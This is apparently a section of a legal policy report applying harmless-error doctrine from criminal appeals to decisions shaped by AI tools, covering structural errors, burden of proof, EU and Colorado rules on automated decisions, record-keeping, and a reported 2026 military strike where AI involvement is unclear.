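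Appeal courts forgave prosecutors' errors more often than judges' errors, partly because jurors probably pay more attention to a judge. Posner and Landes's working paper *Harmless Error* (2000) gives a second reason, that a judge who fails to correct a prosecutor has quite likely also failed to correct the defence.

They found that courts were more likely to call an error harmful, and reverse, when the prosecutor or judge had made it intentionally. Jurors usually cannot tell whether a lawyer broke a rule on purpose, so intent should not change an error's effect on them. But a prosecutor who breaks a rule deliberately presumably expects that to help her case, so intent is evidence about p. Judges may also want to discourage other prosecutors from doing the same. If so, they are adding a term for deterrence, D, and reversing when p × H + D > R. If D is large enough, they would reverse even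 when they were sure that the error had changed nothing.

The law professor Justin Murray thinks courts give deterrence too little weight. In an abstract quoted in the American Judges Association's *Should We Rethink Harmless Error?* (2020), he writes that reviewing courts are supposed to make sure lower courts follow procedural rules, and he calls the harmless-error rule "a major culprit" in their failure to do so. But nobody has a good way to measure D. Edwards raises this objection to an earlier article by Murray, which asks judges to weigh all the interests a procedure serves without explaining how to identify or add them up.

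Deterrence is easier to justify when the error comes from software that an office can fix. Suppose the benefits office learned in January that its tool was mixing up people with similar names and kept using it until June. Reopening every denial from those months, including those the tool probably did not affect, would give the office a reason to act sooner next time. The case for deterrence is weaker when nobody could have noticed the error.

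### An inquiry into "an alternate universe"

For some errors, American courts reverse a conviction without asking whether the error influenced the verdict. In *Arizona v. Fulminante*, Rehnquist, writing for five justices, distinguished trial errors from structural errors. A trial error happens while the lawyers are presenting the case, and judges can weigh its effect against the other evidence. A structural error affects "the framework within which the trial proceeds", as when the judge is biased or the defendant has no lawyer, and requires automatic reversal. Edwards lists eleven kinds of structural error that the Supreme Court has recognised, including closing the trial to the public and choosing jurors by race.

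In Arizona v. Fulminante, one majority of the Supreme Court classified the admission of a coerced confession as a trial error. A different majority held that Arizona had failed to prove the error harmless, partly because jurors might have believed Donna's account of a second confession only after hearing about the first.

In *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why the effects of some errors are impossible to judge. Gonzalez-Lopez, charged in Missouri with a marijuana conspiracy, hired a California lawyer, Joseph Low. The trial judge wrongly refused to let Low appear. During the trial, a marshal sat between Low and the replacement lawyer, and the jury convicted Gonzalez-Lopez.

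Scalia, writing for five justices, held that Gonzalez-Lopez did not have to show that Low would have done better. Another lawyer would have investigated differently, picked different jurors and questioned witnesses in another style. He might have negotiated a guilty plea, leaving no trial to compare. To estimate the effect, judges would have to guess at those choices and their consequences, which Scalia called "a speculative inquiry into what might have occurred in an alternate universe". He contrasted this with *Strickland* claims about a bad lawyer's work, where judges can ask what difference particular mistakes made.

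He also noted that the difficulty of showing harm is only one of the Court's reasons for calling an error structural. Some errors always make a trial unfair, and for others, harm is irrelevant. For example, defendants who represent themselves usually do worse than they would with a lawyer, so a court that required proof of harm would almost never enforce the right to self-representation.

Justice Samuel Alito and three others dissented, arguing that a second-choice lawyer may be just as good or better. Alito imagined a case in which a judge wrongly excludes an inexperienced lawyer, and a famous one takes over and wins acquittals on most of the charges. Under the majority's rule, the client could still demand a new trial on the rest. Alito's best argument was that automatic reversal is unnecessary, because if nobody can tell what effect an error had, the prosecution cannot prove it harmless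 beyond a reasonable doubt and will lose anyway.

That is right if judges apply the burden as written, but they often do not. According to Edwards, many appeal decisions seem to place the burden on the defendant by mistake. Automatic reversal is cruder, but a judge who already believes the defendant is guilty finds it harder to get around.

### Should some AI errors be structural?

Most of the AI errors discussed so far resemble trial errors. A false income report is a single mistake at an identifiable place in the file, and a reviewer can ask what the caseworker would have done without it. But if an office uses one AI system to choose which claims to investigate, write the interview questions and summarise the answers, and that system turns out to be badly faulty, the reviewer cannot reconstruct a corrected file, because different questions would have produced different answers. The reviewer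 is then in the position Scalia described. Setting the decision aside without asking about influence is a reasonable response, and it usually costs less than a retrial.

One argument against a general rule of this kind is that an office could avoid it by hiding its use of AI. The appeal judges in Chubut discovered the chatbot only because their colleague forgot to delete a line, and a rule that voids decisions when AI use is discovered would favor people who remove such traces more carefully. Another is that large offices may run every claim through the same software, so one serious fault could force them to redo thousands of correct decisions while new claimants wait. It is also hard to see why a bad summary should void a denial if software wrote it but not if a tired official did.

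The Supreme Court of India has adopted something close to automatic reversal for rulings based on fake precedents. Fake precedents are an easier case than faulty summaries, because no judge has a good reason to rely on a fake precedent, whereas a faulty summary is usually mostly accurate.

A presumption would meet most of these objections, though reviewers would have to enforce it. When an AI system has shaped which evidence exists, the reviewer would assume that its faults changed the decision unless the office showed otherwise. An office with good records could still save a decision that the system plainly did not affect. This is Alito's solution. It is more promising for offices than for criminal appeals because an office can set up its records in advance to meet the burden.

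### Making harm part of the right

Epps, whose brief in Pon's case appeared earlier, takes a more radical approach to excusing errors. He would make harm part of the definition of many constitutional rights. For example, a defendant has the right to confront the witnesses against him. Under Epps's theory, a trial judge who admits an absent witness's statement violates that right only if the conviction rests on the statement. If the statement contributed nothing to the conviction, the judge hasn't violated the right, so the court needs no separate rule to excuse the error.

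The theory also gives a way to identify structural errors. If a right protects people against a kind of process, such as trial by a biased judge, any conviction by that process violates it. If a right protects them against conviction on a kind of evidence, the court has to ask whether that evidence contributed to the conviction. Epps adds that, under the theory, courts could no longer announce a broad right and then quietly undo most of it by calling violations harmless.

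Greabe (2018), in *Criminal Procedure Rights and Harmless Error*, replies that Epps's theory confuses the people who have to obey the rule. A trial judge must decide whether to admit a statement before anyone knows how the jury will vote. Epps agrees that she should exclude it, but Greabe asks on what authority she could do so if the Constitution forbids only evidence that turns out to affect the verdict. He also objects that the same constitutional right would have one definition on appeal and another on habeas corpus, where federal courts apply the looser *Brecht* test to state prisoners. Finally, he argues that Congress would find it harder to pass laws against widespread violations, because it would first have to show that each one had affected a verdict.

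Greabe would continue to treat harm as a question about remedies, but would replace *Chapman* and *Brecht* with a single test borrowed from Traynor. Judges would reverse unless it is highly probable that the error did not affect the judgment.

The same choice arises for automated decisions. A rule might give claimants a right to accurate data, a right not to lose a benefit because of inaccurate data, or a right to have a person decide. Under Epps's distinction, the third is a right to a kind of process, so an office that left the decision to software could not defend itself by proving that a person would have reached the same result. Greabe's first objection applies to the second right, because a caseworker cannot know in advance which inaccuracies will change the result. The office therefore has to tell her to avoid all of them, however the law defines the right.

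### Who has to prove influence

Edwards suggests that the burden of proof should fall on whoever was better placed to prevent the error. A prosecutor who uses a coerced confession should have to prove it harmless, while a defendant whose own lawyer forgot a witness should have to prove that the omission mattered. For the false income report, the burden would clearly fall on the office, which chose the tool and could have checked the report against a bank statement.

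American appeal courts also consider whether the injured party objected in time. According to *Does It Matter Who Objects?*, a Texas Law Review article, failing to object at trial greatly affects how appeal courts review the error, which gives lawyers a reason to object while the judge can still correct it. That reasoning does not apply to a claimant who never saw the report.

Legislators and courts have begun to write rules on how much an automated system must influence a decision before people get legal protection, and on who must prove that influence. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring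 German court had reported that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The ruling closed a gap in legal protection, because the lender was unable to explain the score and SCHUFA refused to do so.

A reviewer can apply the SCHUFA test just by looking at the pattern across many loans, without knowing what a particular loan officer thought. This suits a rule that tells companies in advance which safeguards they must provide.

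The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems. An injured person normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. However, the court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, causation or both are likely. The court must then presume them, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective.

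These presumptions would not help our claimant. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused benefit.

### What became of Colorado's "substantial factor"

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered systems that made important decisions about people or were a "substantial factor" in them, meaning that the output assisted in the decision and was capable of altering its outcome. The law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that businesses complained about the burden, the AI company xAI sued, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the law. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

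The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the statute) and must also affect the outcome.

*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, suggests that the new wording may set a lower bar, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. But the second condition seems to raise the bar, because the old law required only that the output could alter the outcome. Read literally, "affects the outcome" requires the reviewer to ask what would have happened without the tool. The statute's examples of how an output can affect an outcome, however, are about the process, such as scoring, recommending or "meaningfully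 altering how a consequential decision is made". A denial that the caseworker would have made anyway might therefore fall outside the law under the general phrase and inside it under the examples. This is close to the difference between *Strickland* and *Chapman*, and the drafters have not clearly chosen between them.

Colorado's attorney general is writing rules that may settle when AI influence on a decision counts. The August draft offered a low and a high threshold for "non-de minimis", according to a report from Taiwan by 葉安庭 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. An October version includes a "material influence presumption". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wants the presumption narrowed to match the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two allies want stronger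 rules.

| Rule | How much the system must influence the decision | What the person affected gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law after *SCHUFA* | The decision-maker draws strongly on the score | Limits on automated decisions; human intervention |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect caused the damage, which courts sometimes presume | Compensation |
| Colorado, 2024 (never in force) | Substantial factor | Notice, correction, appeal |
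| Colorado, from January 2027 | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | Notice, correction, human review |
| California, from January 2027 | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice, access, often a right to opt out |

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the Colorado and California rules take effect on the same day but have very different thresholds. The caseworker who reads an AI report and then makes up her own mind would probably fall under Colorado's rules but not California's.

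In Colorado, a person who receives an adverse decision that a covered system materially influenced can ask for a new review by someone with authority to overturn it. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and may not simply defer to the system. The claimant does not have to show that the tool was wrong or that its error changed anything. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when decisions are easy to redo, and it fits the threshold formula because the office redoes the decision without first estimating p. The law requires this review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable", so R is still open to dispute.

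The law's weak point is that the office initially decides whether its own tool materially influenced the denial. If it decides the tool did not, it doesn't have to send the notice that tells the claimant to ask. She cannot sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The law also excludes tools that staff use solely to summarise information for human review, so it probably would not cover a summary that left out the doctor's letter. An office might argue that a tool that checks for undeclared income is fraud prevention, which the law largely exempts.

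Colorado also changed who pays when such a system leads to unlawful discrimination. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law divides liability by comparative fault, whereas the old law made it joint. A court may therefore have to apportion responsibility between a tool's developer and the office that used it, which raises the problems with assigning shares described in the last section.

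### What an office would have to record

Without records, the burden of proof works badly whether the claimant or the office has it, because the side with the burden loses. The office would then lose even when the error was harmless. But only the office can create the records, which is another reason to give it the burden.

Colorado's law requires offices to keep, for three years after a decision, the records needed to show that they complied. Its examples are version numbers, change logs and notes on fixes. These would help a reviewer identify which version of the tool produced the false income report, but not whether the caseworker opened it. The tests described in this report need considerably more:

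| Record | What a reviewer could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact input and output, the version and settings, and any random numbers the system used | Confirm the error, correct it and run the tool again |
| Who opened the output, and when | Rule out influence if the decision came first |
| Everyone and everything else that received the output | Find evidence that the error contaminated |
| The decision-maker's provisional decision before seeing the output | Compare it with the final decision |
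| The same person's past decisions in similar cases | Estimate what she would have done without the error |
| A random sample of cases decided without the tool | Measure how much the tool changes decisions in general |

The provisional decision is probably the most useful record, because it comes closest to capturing Y(no error), the decision this person would have received without the error. The caseworker reads the file, enters "deny" or "grant", and only then sees the AI report. This also takes the most work, since she has to consider every claim twice, and an office that bought the tool to save time may refuse to do it. As a compromise, the office could require it for a random tenth of claims, which would give good averages but leave most individual denials without a provisional decision on record.

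Staff who know that a log may be used against them may tailor their entries. A caseworker could enter a quick "deny" every time, so that the tool never appears to have changed her mind. Offices can reduce this by having the software record times automatically instead of asking staff for reasons. Three years may also be too short. Wetmore notes that the 200 prisoners in Garrett's study served an average of twelve years before DNA tests cleared them.

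The most serious recent example of missing information is a 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli campaign. American forces were choosing targets with Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

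A human made the final decision, as in the caseworker's example, but that does not show what influenced it. The reports of outdated intelligence do not show this either. If an old database listed the school as a military building, Claude may have repeated the mistake, moved the building up a list of targets, or had nothing to do with it. Even in the first two cases, its contribution might have made no difference, because officers could have read the same database entry themselves.

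The records in the table would separate these possibilities. An investigator would need to know what Claude was asked about that building, how it replied, the age of the data it received, when each officer opened the reply, when someone approved the strike, and who received the warnings. The Pentagon may have all of this, but it had not released its findings by 26 November. A company that supplies a model for someone else's system may never see such records.

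Nobody can redo a strike, so R in the formula has to mean something else here, such as the disruption from suspending the system until investigators know what went wrong. H is then the harm of another strike like this one. Because H is so large, even a small chance that the system contributed would justify a very disruptive suspension.
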